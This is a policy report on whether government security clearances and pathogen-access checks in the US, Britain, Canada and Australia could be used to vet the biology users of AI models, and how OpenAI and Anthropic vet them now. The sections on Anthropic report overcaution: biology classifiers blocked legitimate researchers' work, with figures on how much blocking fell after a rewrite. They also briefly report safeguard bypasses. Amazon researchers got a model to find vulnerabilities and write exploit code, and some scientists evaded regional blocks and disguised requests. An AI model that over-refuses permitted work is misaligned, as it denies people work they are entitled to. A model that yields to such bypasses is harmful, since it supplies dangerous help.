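Federal agencies generally have to accept each other's clearance decisions, a rule known as reciprocity. The current version is *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Suppose a microbiologist with a Secret clearance moves from an Army laboratory to one run by the Department of Energy. Energy officials look up the existing decision in a government database. They may not ask for a new questionnaire, reopen the old investigation or start new checks unless an exception applies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Checklist of Exceptions* includes:

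- a clearance that is only interim or temporary;
- an investigation that is too old or otherwise out of scope;
- substantial information suggesting that the person may no longer meet the standard;
- for highly sensitive programmes, a polygraph requirement, or a clearance that an agency granted with a waiver or conditions.

Transfers within the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, took about two days on average in the spring of 2026. Other agencies may be slower. INSA's *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a paper from an intelligence industry association, says that some intelligence agencies refuse a transfer just because a routine reinvestigation is under way, and that the directive leaves too much room for interpretation. Nobody can say how common such refusals are. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 57% of the reciprocity figures it examined from seven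 agencies were inaccurate or incomplete.

Reciprocity also has limits inside the government, where a security clearance does not exempt anyone from the select agent check. An AI company would have even less claim to reciprocity, because the directive governs federal agencies. INSA reports that the government restricts even defence contractors' access to the database they need to confirm clearances.

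### How many people hold a clearance

About 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive position on 1 October 2022, the date of the latest official government-wide count. That is roughly 600 times the number with select agent approval. GAO's figure is higher than the number of clearances in use because it includes everyone who is eligible. It is also approximate, since most of the population statistics GAO checked in 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete.

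In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, 1.3 million of them at the Top Secret level, according to an ODNI report cited in ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022). As of August 2022, ODNI had not published a detailed report for any later year.

A newer count covers only the Department of War. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, says roughly 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had it. The total includes people who have left their jobs but are still eligible, and omits four intelligence agencies. The government doesn't give people access to every secret just because they passed an investigation, and an AI company could similarly require a current research project as well as a clearance.

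The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says a clearance investigation examines "loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability". An infantry officer, a linguist and a virologist can all hold the same clearance, so the project would have to supply all the evidence about biology. About 93% of the people in GAO's count work for the Defense Department or its contractors, while most academic biology is unclassified and gives university scientists no reason to have a clearance. With rare exceptions, people who are not US citizens can't get one, although many can pass the select agent check.

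### Port-worker cards and hazardous-materials licences

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs a lighter check called a security threat assessment. People mainly need it to get either a Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card for entering secure areas of ports and ships without an escort, or a hazardous materials endorsement, which allows holders of a commercial driving licence to carry dangerous loads.

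The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for security threat assessments* gives four grounds for refusal: a disqualifying crime, an unsuitable immigration status, past commitment to a mental health facility or a ruling that the person lacks mental capacity, and TSA's judgement that the person is a security threat. These grounds overlap with the select agent criteria but differ in important details.

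| | Select agent check | TSA assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | Any crime punishable by more than a year in prison, however old | Listed crimes. Some, such as espionage, always count, while others, such as robbery, count only if the conviction or release from prison is recent |
| Drug use | Bars the person | Not a separate ground, though dealing is a listed crime |
| Foreign police records | Canada is the only country the FBI names | Can include information from Interpol |
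| Exceptions | None for the automatic criteria | TSA can waive some disqualifications |
| Normal validity | Three years | Five years |

Someone convicted of robbery 20 years ago could therefore get a port-worker card but not a select agent approval. The TSA check may be better at finding some foreign problems because it uses Interpol information and terrorist watchlists, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *TWIC, HME and TSAPre ✓ Application Program Disqualifying Offenses/Factors*. But it does not assess scientific training or research.

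The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) rules for reusing other government checks are more helpful to an AI company than its screening criteria. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, TSA can decide that another government check is comparable to its own. It considers the other check's minimum standards, how often the other agency repeats it, when the person last passed, and whether it includes biometric identification and a biometric credential.

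TSA has decided that the assessment for a hazardous materials endorsement is comparable to the one for a port-worker card. A driver who has the endorsement doesn't need a second assessment to get the card, but still has to enrol, provide fingerprints and pay a fee. The new card expires five years after the date on the earlier credential, so a driver can't use one check to extend another indefinitely. TSA also accepts the assessment behind the Free and Secure Trade card, which a different agency, Customs and Border Protection, issues to lorry drivers who cross the border.

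If an AI company applied TSA's test to select agent approval, the main thing missing would be a credential the scientist could present.

### Chemical plants and the terrorist watchlist

From 2015 to 2023, private chemical companies used federal vetting to help decide whom to admit to dangerous areas. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007 to protect plants with chemicals that terrorists could release or turn into weapons. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites, or 7% of the country's chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*.

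These sites had to run background checks on staff and unescorted visitors. They could check identity, criminal history and the right to work on their own, but they couldn't search the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS therefore created the Personnel Surety Program, which gave them four ways to meet the requirement.

| Option | What the site did | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vetting | Sent the person's name, date of birth and other details to DHS | That DHS had received the details |
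| Reuse of another DHS check | Sent details of the person's enrolment, for example for a hazardous materials endorsement | Whether DHS could confirm the enrolment |
| Electronic card check | Read a port-worker card electronically | Whether the card was valid |
| Visual check | Looked at a credential from any federal programme that regularly searched the watchlist | Only what it could see on the credential |

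Under direct vetting, DHS did not routinely tell a site whether a person had passed. Its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Personnel Surety Program* (2015) made the department responsible for resolving possible matches and involving law enforcement, which might contact the site during an investigation. A manager could therefore submit a name and never learn whether the person was on the watchlist. The arrangement could still protect the plant, because the authorities knew where the person worked. It would be much less useful to an AI company, which needs an answer before deciding whether to unlock an account.

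The visual check was the easiest to use and the least secure. DHS acknowledged that someone looking at a card might not notice that it was fake, expired or revoked. The electronic options reduced this risk, but a site still needed a procedure for people whose enrolment DHS could no longer confirm.

Companies had objected to the scheme before it began. The department's February 2014 notice addressed the burden of submitting the same person's details more than once, possible delays in entering restricted areas, and privacy. Duplication was a particular problem for contractors and drivers who visited several plants and might already have a federal card. Accepting existing checks reduced that burden. Even so, the department took eight years to start the vetting and did not extend it to all high-risk sites until 2019.

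When the programme ended, DHS was continuously vetting about 500,000 people. It had identified 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000, though the true rate may be lower because people joined and left over the years. A watchlist match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. The vetting cost DHS about $500,000 a year, or roughly $1 for each person covered at the end, excluding the companies' costs.

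### The programme since 2023

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). DHS lost the power to enforce the security standards and stopped vetting chemical workers under the programme.

In *Congress Must Act*, the American Chemistry Council urged Congress to restore the programme, including the watchlist checks. All six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed called the loss of vetting the biggest security challenge since the lapse, and DHS officials agreed. GAO chose these organisations partly for their experience of the programme, so they don't represent every chemical company.

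In September 2026, GAO recommended that DHS find a way for chemical companies to vet staff voluntarily, and seek new legal authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing the legal, privacy and resource problems of collecting sensitive personal information and the need to let people challenge mistakes. Officials had also told GAO that they couldn't predict how many sites would join a voluntary scheme. The vetting programme therefore remains closed, although the watchlist and the port-worker card still exist.

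### What made reuse possible

Besides a completed background check, all three systems needed a common standard, a way to confirm the result, legal authority and, in most cases, an organisation to put the person forward.

| | Security clearances | TSA assessments | Chemical-site vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Common guidelines and levels of investigation | TSA's finding that another check is comparable | Recurring checks against the same watchlist |
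| Card or query service | Government databases | Cards and enrolment records | DHS queries, electronic card checks or visual inspection |
| Legal basis | Executive orders and the 2018 directive | Federal regulation | A law that expired in 2023 |
| Sponsor | An agency or contractor with a suitable job | None, but the applicant needs a relevant job or licence | The chemical site |

Chemical companies are the closest parallel to AI companies, because both are private businesses that would like to use information only the government holds. While their programme lasted, chemical companies had the advantage that the law required the checks, which gave DHS a defined group of sites and a mandate to serve them. AI companies have no such law. A request to vet their biology users would be voluntary, could involve an unpredictable number of people and would raise the same privacy concerns that led DHS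 to turn down the chemical industry.

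## Laboratory security checks in Britain, Canada and Australia

The checks described so far are all American, so an AI company that relied on them could recognise very few life scientists who work abroad. Britain, Canada and Australia also screen people who work with dangerous pathogens, and the company might try to accept their checks too, but only Canada gives the scientist a clearance. Australia gives the result to the employer, and Britain issues nothing unless a minister decides to keep someone out.

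### Britain excludes people but does not approve them

Part 7 of the UK's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* deals with pathogens and toxins that terrorists could use to endanger life. Its duties fall mainly on the organisation that occupies the premises, such as a university or company. The organisation must notify the Home Secretary before it keeps or uses any pathogen or toxin on the act's list. The police can then ask what the organisation holds and how it protects those materials, order better security, and enter to inspect the premises after two working days' notice.

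The police can also demand a list of everyone who has access to the agents, the laboratory or the whole site. Once a university has supplied the list, it can give that access to someone new, such as a newly hired virologist, only after sending the police a supplementary list with the person's full name, date of birth, address and nationality and then waiting 30 days. The chief officer of police can agree to a shorter wait.

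During that time or later, the Home Secretary can sign a direction ordering the university to keep the virologist out, but must believe this is necessary for national security. If no direction arrives, the virologist can start work after the 30 days.

The act does not specify which records to search during the wait and, unlike US law, does not list disqualifying events. Someone the Home Secretary excludes can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission. The commission applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether the Home Secretary made the decision properly rather than deciding afresh whether the person is dangerous.

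A virologist who starts work in Britain has no certificate or expiry date, only the absence of an objection. This could mean that officials searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they hardly looked. The police may never have asked some laboratories for a list, because the act allows them to demand one but does not oblige them to. Britain does a great deal of pathogen research, but its pathogen law gives scientists no equivalent of the FBI-based approval to show an AI company. Some employers may vet their staff in other ways.

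A British university could confirm to an AI company that a scientist was on the list it gives the police. The list should be accurate, since knowingly giving the police false information is punishable by up to five years in prison. The university's confirmation would be reasonable evidence that the scientist worked there and had access to listed agents, but poor evidence that anyone had checked the scientist's background.

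The list that the UK Government attaches to the act also differs from the American one. It includes dengue virus, which is not a select agent, and pandemic influenza strains as a category. That category appears to cover H2N2, which the US list omits.

### Canada's clearance belongs to the scientist

Canada requires a clearance for unescorted access to "security sensitive biological agents". These are high-risk human pathogens, and toxins above set quantities, that are on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. According to the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity*, people who open shipments of these agents or care for experimentally infected animals also need the clearance.

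The scientist applies through an online portal and supplies fingerprints, five years of addresses, jobs and education, and identification for any spouse or partner. Foreign nationals can apply, but a laboratory licensed to hold the agents must endorse every application, so a scientist who only wants help from an AI model cannot qualify.

Under the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015), the health minister must obtain:

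- a criminal record check;
- a check of police files, including intelligence;
- a credit check;
- a security assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency.

Foreign nationals must also provide a police certificate from every jurisdiction where they have lived in the past five years, if that jurisdiction issues them. Canadians must do the same if they have spent more than 90 days of that period abroad on personal travel or non-government business. These certificates should reveal some of the foreign convictions that the FBI's search is likely to miss. But a certificate would be of little use if the applicant was secretly working for the government that issued it.

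In Canada, the minister must grant the clearance unless the applicant poses an "undue risk" to public health, safety or security. An old conviction does not automatically bar an applicant, because the minister considers how serious it was and how long ago it happened. The minister also considers the applicant's associates and whether someone could pressure the applicant into causing harm, which is presumably one reason for the credit check. A refusal by another country also counts, so a scientist who failed the American check would have to overcome that but might still be cleared.

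A clearance lasts for up to five years, and the minister can set a shorter period for someone who poses more risk. Scientists can keep their clearance when they change laboratories, but each new laboratory has to endorse their need for access. Holders must report any new criminal conviction without delay. If a laboratory bars a holder from its premises and gives its reasons, the minister can suspend the clearance everywhere. In the American programme, by contrast, a suspension can go unreported.

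Refusal also has stronger effects in Canada than in the United States. A person the minister has refused cannot enter the restricted area, even with an escort, unless the laboratory has removed the agents or locked them away. Under the regulations in force in December 2024, as published by the Government of Canada, that person had to wait five years before becoming eligible again.

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) requires the minister to notify applicants in writing of the decision on their security clearance. A Canadian scientist should therefore have a document to show an AI company, which an American scientist may lack. But the document would not show whether the clearance was later suspended or revoked. When the minister revokes a clearance, notice goes to the holder and the laboratories that endorsed them. The act allows the minister, in certain circumstances,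 to disclose personal information without consent to listed recipients. These include other governments and outside advisers, but not companies vetting their customers.

A 2026 amendment published by the Government of Canada requires laboratories to include people who can access a facility remotely, by telecommunications, on their lists of authorised persons. Because the amendment concerns access to licensed facilities, it would not cover a scientist asking an AI model about a virus from home.

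### The two scientists removed from the Winnipeg laboratory

On 5 July 2019, police escorted Xiangguo Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng, out of Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which works on the most dangerous human viruses. Qiu had worked there since 2003 and had shared a national award in 2018 for discovering an Ebola treatment. Both scientists were Canadian citizens originally from China. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the laboratory, dismissed them in January 2021. After a long dispute with Parliament, the government released more than 600 pages of redacted records in February 2024.

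Qiu held a Secret clearance, the ordinary government kind, according to *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada*, a Canadian House of Commons committee report that draws on those records. The report does not mention the separate clearance for pathogens, but Qiu presumably had that as well, because the rules had required it since the end of 2015 for unescorted work with agents such as Ebola virus.

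The investigators' findings mostly concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions and poor protection of the laboratory's information:

- Qiu had applied to China's Thousand Talents Program, which offers researchers abroad money and facilities in return for sharing their knowledge. She had also left several Chinese positions off the CV she used in Canada.
- In 2017 she gave a talk at the Wuhan Institute of Virology without her employer's approval, and the institute paid for the trip.
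- CSIS concluded that she had given at least two employees of a Chinese institution access to the laboratory, and that she had lied when CSIS interviewed her.
- Cheng entered the building with a colleague's passcode. He had also received vials of mouse protein from China in a package labelled as kitchen utensils.

CSIS assessed that Qiu had acted in a way that threatened national security, and that Cheng might do so or disclose sensitive information. CTV News' *Fired scientists played down links to China, failed to protect information* reports that the agency removed their clearances over questions about their loyalty and the risk that a foreign entity could coerce or exploit them.

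How far China directed the scientists' alleged actions remained in dispute. Global News reported that foreign agents did not appear to have guided them, while Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), a briefing for ministers, described the Thousand Talents Program as a way China obtains Canadian research. The agency rejected grievances in which the scientists argued that the investigations had been unfair. A police investigation was still open in May 2024, and by then the couple had reportedly moved to China.

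Witnesses also disagreed about a shipment of live Ebola and Henipah viruses that the laboratory sent to Wuhan in March 2019. Qiu initiated the transfer, but the agency authorised it and said it followed the rules. The shipment left eight days after private investigators hired by the agency recommended a formal inquiry into both scientists. A former head of CSIS told the committee that the shipment should not have happened. The laboratory's then scientific director defended the process, though he said that by 2024 he could see why people would be concerned.

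An AI company relying on a clearance should pay particular attention to the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | CSIS briefs the agency's security staff on insider threats, and the agency then raises concerns about both scientists |
| July 2019 | Police escort them out of the laboratory |
| August 2020 | The agency suspends their security status |
| January 2021 | The agency revokes their clearances and dismisses them |

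For 13 months after the scientists lost access to the building, their security status was apparently still in force. A company checking it every day would have seen no sign of a problem. The laboratory could have warned the company much earlier, but only by sharing an unproven suspicion. There was also a reason for the delay. The agency's president told the committee that investigators needed evidence rather than allegations, partly because of the effect on other Chinese Canadian researchers.

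Nobody established that either scientist planned to hurt anyone with a virus, so the case does not show that Canada's pathogen clearance fails to stop attackers. An AI company mainly worried about a biological attack might not disqualify a scientist for undisclosed academic posts. It would have more reason to worry about a scientist who passed restricted answers to people the company had not vetted, a problem similar to the one CSIS described in its conclusion about access to the laboratory.

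### Australia gives the employer a result

Australia also regulates security-sensitive biological agents, in two tiers. The Australian CDC's *SSBA* (2026), a government fact sheet, says that a National Health Security check is mandatory for people who handle the higher-risk Tier 1 agents or enter facilities that handle them. The check is only recommended for Tier 2.

Australia also generally requires the check for people who need access to sensitive information about Tier 1 agents. This makes its scheme closer to what an AI company needs, which is a way to control access to information, than the American scheme, which controls access to the agents themselves. But the Australian rule covers people dealing with registered laboratories, such as IT staff who can open protected files, and does not restrict general knowledge of how a pathogen works.

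In Australia, the laboratory verifies the person's identity from official documents, takes their photograph, and applies on their behalf to AusCheck, a background-checking unit in the Department of Home Affairs. AusCheck's *Privacy notice for National Health Security (NHS) background checks* describes two main checks. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission looks for criminal records in every Australian jurisdiction, and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic intelligence agency, assesses whether the person could threaten national security. The laboratory can also ask for a check of the person's right to work.

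AusCheck compares any convictions with a list of relevant offences and tells the laboratory the outcome. The Australian Department of Health's *SSBA Standards* (2022) sets out what each one means:

| Result | What the laboratory may do |
|---|---|
| Eligible | Authorise the person for up to two years |
| Qualified | Decide for itself, after seeing the relevant convictions, and authorise the person for up to 12 months |
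| Not eligible | It must not authorise the person |

Even an "eligible" result does not guarantee access, because the laboratory must also train the person and can apply its own stricter criteria. Two scientists with the same "qualified" result could therefore have different access if their employers judged the same kind of conviction differently. An AI company would have to decide whether to rely on AusCheck's result or the employer's decision.

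Scientists cannot transfer an employer's authorisation to another organisation, but if they consent, a new laboratory can obtain the result of their check from AusCheck and use it until the original two years or 12 months run out. AusCheck also runs an online service that verifies whether someone is eligible for authorisation, similar to the query service that an AI company would want from the US government. Only registered laboratories, inspectors of the scheme, and authorities with law enforcement or national security functions can use AusCheck's records, so an AI company would again need a change in the rules.

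Such a change would have some precedent. The Australian Government's *AusCheck Regulations 2017* (2017) already provide for checks on people connected with airports, ports, major events and critical infrastructure, and some of the organisations that use these checks are private companies. Individuals can also apply for a check themselves, if AusCheck invites them, as part of the Global Entry programme, which allows faster entry to the United States. But the regulations specify each purpose separately, and vetting users of an AI model is not one of them.

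A scientist convicted of a relevant offence must tell the laboratory, which has two business days to tell AusCheck. The scientist's authorisation is then on hold until AusCheck completes a new check. Because this process relies on scientists to report their own convictions, a company could not count on learning of every conviction before the next renewal.

Australians who already have a national security clearance at one of the three main levels do not need the check. Canada, by contrast, does not treat any other clearance, Canadian or foreign, as equivalent to its pathogen clearance, according to the frequently asked questions in the Government of Canada's *Biosecurity* guidance. An applicant can still cite another clearance in support.

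### The same scientist in different countries

The three systems compare as follows:

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Home Secretary, if excluding someone | Health minister | AusCheck issues the result, then the laboratory decides |
| Records searched | Not specified in the act | Criminal, police, intelligence and credit records | Criminal and intelligence records |
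| What the person gets | No approval, only the absence of an exclusion | A personal clearance | A result that the employer uses to authorise them |
| How long it lasts | No fixed period | Up to five years | Two years, or 12 months if "qualified" |
| Who starts the process | The laboratory, by listing staff for the police | The scientist, with a laboratory's endorsement | The laboratory, with the scientist's consent |
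| Number of holders | No approvals to count | Not given in the official guidance | Not given in the official guidance |

The Canadian and Australian groups are probably small. If each country had as many holders per head as the United States, Canada would have about 1,100 and Australia about 700. These figures are guesses, partly because the American list also covers crop diseases. Adding them to the US total would give about 10,700 people, or 0.6% to 1.2% of the estimated number of life scientists worldwide. Accepting all three countries' checks would therefore exclude almost as many scientists as accepting only the American one.

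Requiring a government approval would also treat similar scientists differently. Four virologists with the same training might each be designing an Ebola vaccine at a university that holds the live virus. The Canadian could show the AI company a written decision. The American and the Australian would need their laboratories to vouch for them, and the Australian might have a security clearance in place of the pathogen check. The British virologist could meet every legal requirement and still have no approval for anyone to confirm, so the company would exclude that scientist because Britain chose to regulate laboratories differently.

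Suppose each of the four had a 20-year-old conviction for a fraud offence punishable by more than a year in prison. The American would fail automatically unless the conviction had been pardoned or expunged. The Canadian minister would weigh the conviction's age and seriousness. In Australia the outcome would depend on whether the offence was on the relevant list and, if the result was "qualified", on the employer. The British virologist could keep working unless the Home Secretary saw a threat to national security. An AI company that accepted the American, Canadian and Australian approvals as equivalent would be applying three different standards.

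The company could try to fill the British gap by accepting a letter from the scientist's university. That would be fairer to British scientists, but an American at a university without select agents could reasonably ask why a letter from their employer was not good enough too. The company could instead require the same commercial background check everywhere. That would be more consistent but would give up the search of intelligence files, the part of the Canadian, Australian and American checks that a private company cannot reproduce.

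## How OpenAI and Anthropic vet biology users

OpenAI and Anthropic already give some biology users more help than the public gets. By their own descriptions, they mostly vet the user's organisation, checking whether it does genuine research, what it wants the model for and who oversees the accounts. By contrast, for about two weeks in June 2026, the US government tried to keep all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models.

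### OpenAI's two levels of access

OpenAI's lower level, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers the general-purpose models that most customers use. The higher level covers GPT-Rosalind, a model the company built for life sciences research.

An organisation applies for the lower level through someone authorised to act for it. It must prove identity and affiliation, describe its research, and be willing to supply more documents whenever OpenAI asks, before or after approval. The permitted uses are broad and include vaccine and drug development, genomics, laboratory support, regulatory work and supervised teaching.

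A company that applies to OpenAI warrants that its answers are true and promises to report any changes. OpenAI's terms refer to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. If the company suspects that someone has misused the access or broken into an account, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend the company at any time without a refund.

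The requirements to name an overseer and to report misuse resemble those for select agent laboratories. OpenAI's terms are stricter in one respect, because customers must report even suspected misuse of the model, while a laboratory can suspend a scientist without telling the government. But customers don't have to report worries about how a scientist behaves in the laboratory, and no inspector visits them. Unless OpenAI asks for evidence, it has to rely on what the customer says about its internal controls.

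As of July 2026, OpenAI also described a special access programme for selected institutions that already had service agreements with it. This may be an earlier form of the same arrangement. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse to help with weaponisation and other acute risks.

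OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced two routes to GPT-Rosalind. Under Rosalind Biodefense, the company funds access and provides launch support for trusted developers who are building early detection systems and other defences against biological threats. Separately, selected US government and allied partners can use the model for approved public health and biodefence work. Named partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines.

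One of the first developers, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders. Screeners don't normally have select agent approval, so a rule requiring it could have excluded Fourth Eon. Livermore is a nuclear weapons laboratory and many of its staff hold security clearances, but according to the announcement, it was included for its research on countermeasures. Rosalind Biodefense is also open to qualified applicants worldwide, so OpenAI can't rely on a check that only American laboratories can request.

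### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic at first granted exemptions from its biology classifiers case by case. In 2025 it manually checked whether a user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected information. Projects in a 2026 grant scheme for rare disease research could also be eligible for exemptions if they triggered the classifiers.

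Anthropic now has a formal route for biology users, the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it lets life sciences professionals use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development. Safeguards in other areas, such as cybersecurity, stay in place. The programme also covers the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, again with looser restrictions on biology.

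Access to those weaker models may be more useful than it sounds. On a protein design test published by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For that kind of work, a vetted scientist would benefit mostly from the looser safeguards and only a little from access to the strongest model.

By late August 2026 the programme had enrolled its first participants. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations could use it. Life sciences researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but it is less clear whether a scientist can qualify alone. Anthropic referred to vetted "individuals and organizations" when it announced Mythos 5.1, but describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations. The lack of an employer might therefore be an obstacle for independent researchers, as it is in the select agent programme.

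Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Under that system, automated monitoring continues, but the customer does any human review unless it and Anthropic agree otherwise. The reviewers could then be people who know the research and would notice a request unrelated to it, but Anthropic would depend more on the customer's willingness to review the conversations.

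| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind for biodefence | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An organisation | Research teams, companies and government partners | Life sciences researchers, mainly through organisations |
| What the company asks about | Identity, affiliation, purpose, internal controls | A project with clear public benefit, or an approved government mission | Not listed in the model announcements |
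| What approval unlocks | Biology work on mainline models | OpenAI's specialised life sciences model | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| What stays off limits | Uses outside the approved application | Not specified in the announcement | Work that the other safeguards restrict, such as some cybersecurity tasks |
| Government checks on individuals | The terms mention employers' background checks "where appropriate" | Unmentioned in the announcement | Unmentioned in the model announcements |
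| Published numbers | No total | Some partners named, no total | "First participants", no total |

### Whether a government check counts

The Rosalind Biodefense announcement and Anthropic's pages on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 don't mention select agent registration, the FBI assessment or security clearances. The companies may still consider them. OpenAI can ask for further documents, and an applicant could volunteer a letter from a Responsible Official. A registered laboratory might also cite its federal inspections as evidence of good biosafety and security controls. How much weight either company would give any of this is unknown.

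Anthropic says it developed its programme "in partnership with the US government" and enrolled the first participants with the government's involvement. Officials could have advised on the safeguards, suggested organisations or searched records on the people who would use the model. Only a records search would be the kind of government check this report considers, and it would give Anthropic something close to the query service described earlier. The word "partnership" is too vague to establish that officials ran such searches.

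### What blocking costs legitimate users

Biology-related switches fell by about 85% after Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier in August 2026, which is the best figure on unnecessary blocking. Anthropic took advice from experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted requests from restricted ones. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests.

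About 15 of every 100 switches remained after the change, presumably including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic still restricted. If the tests used a similar mix of requests before and after, the other 85 or so involved questions that Anthropic later decided were safe to answer. The company's alternative to such a broad block was to delay the whole model for users in every field by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

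Anthropic's later Fable 5.1 announcement applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, not to all biology-related switches, so the total may have fallen by less. Neither account gives the number of people the safeguards interrupted or the share of remaining switches that affected legitimate researchers. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports complaints about sessions stopping partway through a task, but these are anecdotes and don't provide either figure.

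The switch to Opus 5 also leaves researchers with a less capable model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The test isn't specific to biology, so it is only a rough measure of how much capability a virologist loses.

For example, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would attach to 12 different targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted ten working designs would need to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100.

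One target was a surface protein of Nipah virus. Mythos's designs bound it about ten times as tightly as the best competition entries aimed at the same region, although an entry aimed at a different region did about as well. A scientist needs no FBI approval for this work, but the public Fable models pass requests for it to Opus.

Anthropic offers discounted places to scientists who are principal investigators, or the equivalent, at academic or non-profit institutions. Once verified, they can add the rest of their laboratory. As of late August 2026, those who worked in biology or chemistry could still use only Opus-class models. The company evidently considers a research post enough to justify a discount but not access to restricted biology.

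### The scientists Anthropic blocked

Anthropic gave a reason for that caution in September 2026, when it disclosed that it had blocked several accounts whose users were doing research that could support the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes five case studies, all involving people the company called "working scientists". In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning.

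One user wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The proposal concerned how easily chikungunya virus spreads and how it evades immunity. Another user, outside the United States, was studying how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe illness. Other cases involved venom toxins and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox.

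All these subjects have legitimate uses. Health agencies want to know which changes in bird flu to watch for, and venom research led to the blood pressure drug captopril. Anthropic acknowledged it could not be certain whether the users intended harm.

Their profession fit both explanations, so it couldn't settle the question. A working scientist is more likely than most people to have a good reason to ask about viral adaptation, but also to have the skills and equipment to act on the answer. A government weapons programme would also need scientists. When Anthropic explained its biology safeguards in August, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

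The users' conduct gave Anthropic more evidence. According to McPhillips, they had bypassed controls that block access from particular regions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Bypassing a regional block is a good reason to close an account, but it is weaker evidence of a weapons project. A scientist in a blocked region might hide their location to use a better tool, and might disguise a harmless question because the classifier kept stopping it.

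The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) attributes the attempts to states. But McPhillips reports that Anthropic did not identify the countries or research institutions involved, so outsiders can't judge whether any government directed the work.

A US records check would probably not have helped. The FBI runs the select agent check only on people whom a registered American laboratory puts forward. At least one of these scientists was outside the United States, and the others had evaded regional blocks, which suggests they were abroad too. If one of them had later joined an American laboratory, they would probably have passed with a clean record, unless they came from a designated state sponsor of terrorism or a federal agency already suspected them.

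The programme also covers only part of this subject matter. Chikungunya virus is not a select agent, so an American scientist could have made the same request without needing an FBI check. Anthropic found these cases by examining account activity, which the FBI's databases don't record.

### The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals

Three months earlier, the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's models by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

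The government did not publish the order at the time, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic also posted notices, first that Mythos 5 was unavailable and then that the export controls on it had ended.

The government acted over cybersecurity rather than biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Digit.fyi, Anthropic responded that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities. The order covered whole models, so a foreign scientist using Fable 5 to analyse climate data lost access along with everyone else.

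Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Blocking only foreign users would presumably have required reliable evidence of every user's nationality, including that of each employee of every business customer. The rule was simple to state, and most people have a passport that would prove their nationality, but the company had no system for collecting that proof. An AI company that suddenly had to require FBI approval would have the same problem.

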